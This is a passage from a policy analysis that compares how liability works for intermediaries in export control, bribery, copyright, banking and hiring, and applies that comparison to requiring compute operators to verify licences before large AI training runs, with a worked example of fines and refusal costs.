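In most of the cases, governments relied on a firm that was easier to find than the wrongdoer but could see only part of what the wrongdoer was doing. The firm often made money from the wrongdoer's business, too. Penalties also affected people and businesses acting lawfully. Banks dropped small money-transfer companies, and some American employers rejected applicants with foreign accents.

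The cases differ in ways that affect whether their rules would suit AI training:

| Field | Can the harm be reversed? | Does anyone complain? | Can the state confirm permission? | How many firms must check? | What does a wrongful refusal cost the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Rarely, once the chips have gone | Seldom | Yes, the exporter applies for the licence itself | A few chip designers, many resellers | A sale, though another buyer may take the chips |
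| Bribery | Partly | Sometimes a losing bidder | No, there is no permit | Very many companies | A contract or an agent |
| Copyright | Largely, by removing the copy | Constantly | No register covers every lawful use | Many hosts | Almost nothing |
| Banking | Partly, by seizing money | Seldom | No, the bank has to judge | Thousands of banks | Often a few hundred dollars |
| Hiring and renting | Largely, by ending the job or tenancy | Seldom | Usually | Millions of employers and landlords | Possible fines for discrimination |
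| AI training | No, once someone has copied the model | Probably nobody | A licence, yes; an exemption, only in part | A few large operators | Up to $52 million in this example |

#### The differences that decide the rule

The main duty has to apply before training starts, because nobody is likely to complain about an unlicensed run and a late notice can't undo one. The rules could rely less on this duty and more on notices if operators had to keep finished models on their own machines until the authority released them. The authority could then discover a run late and still prevent the customer from using the model elsewhere.

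An operator should have to judge less for itself when the state can confirm permission. An AI licensing authority could confirm a licence, which supports strict liability for an operator that fails to ask.

When a customer claims to need no licence, as the shell company does, the operator's position is more like a bank's, and the permit-check defence also requires the monthly comparison of declared and actual use. Secure hardware may reduce this difference. Heim and colleagues, writing in 2024, describe hardware that could let a customer prove certain facts about its work without showing the operator its code or data, though nobody had then fully tested these methods in commercial use. If they work, the customer could prove that it was only running an existing model.

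The law can demand more when few operators can host a large training run. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and this order would need about 56 megawatts. An authority could inspect the usage logs of every operator able to host such a run, which would be impossible with millions of employers, so it can require continuous monitoring instead of relying on a document check. The disadvantage of having few operators is that a refused customer has few others to try.

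The most important factor in setting the penalty and the protection is how much an operator loses by wrongly refusing a customer. An operator that would otherwise leave its chips idle loses $52 million by refusing the shell company. In a shortage, it might rent them to someone else and lose only $1 million. The risk of a $346 million fine above which it would refuse then falls from 15 percent to about 0.3 percent. At that threshold, the careful operator in the earlier example would refuse the customer under strict liability, where its risk is 3 percent, and under the uncertain defence, where it is 1 percent. It would still serve the customer under the safe harbour, where the risk is 0.15 percent.
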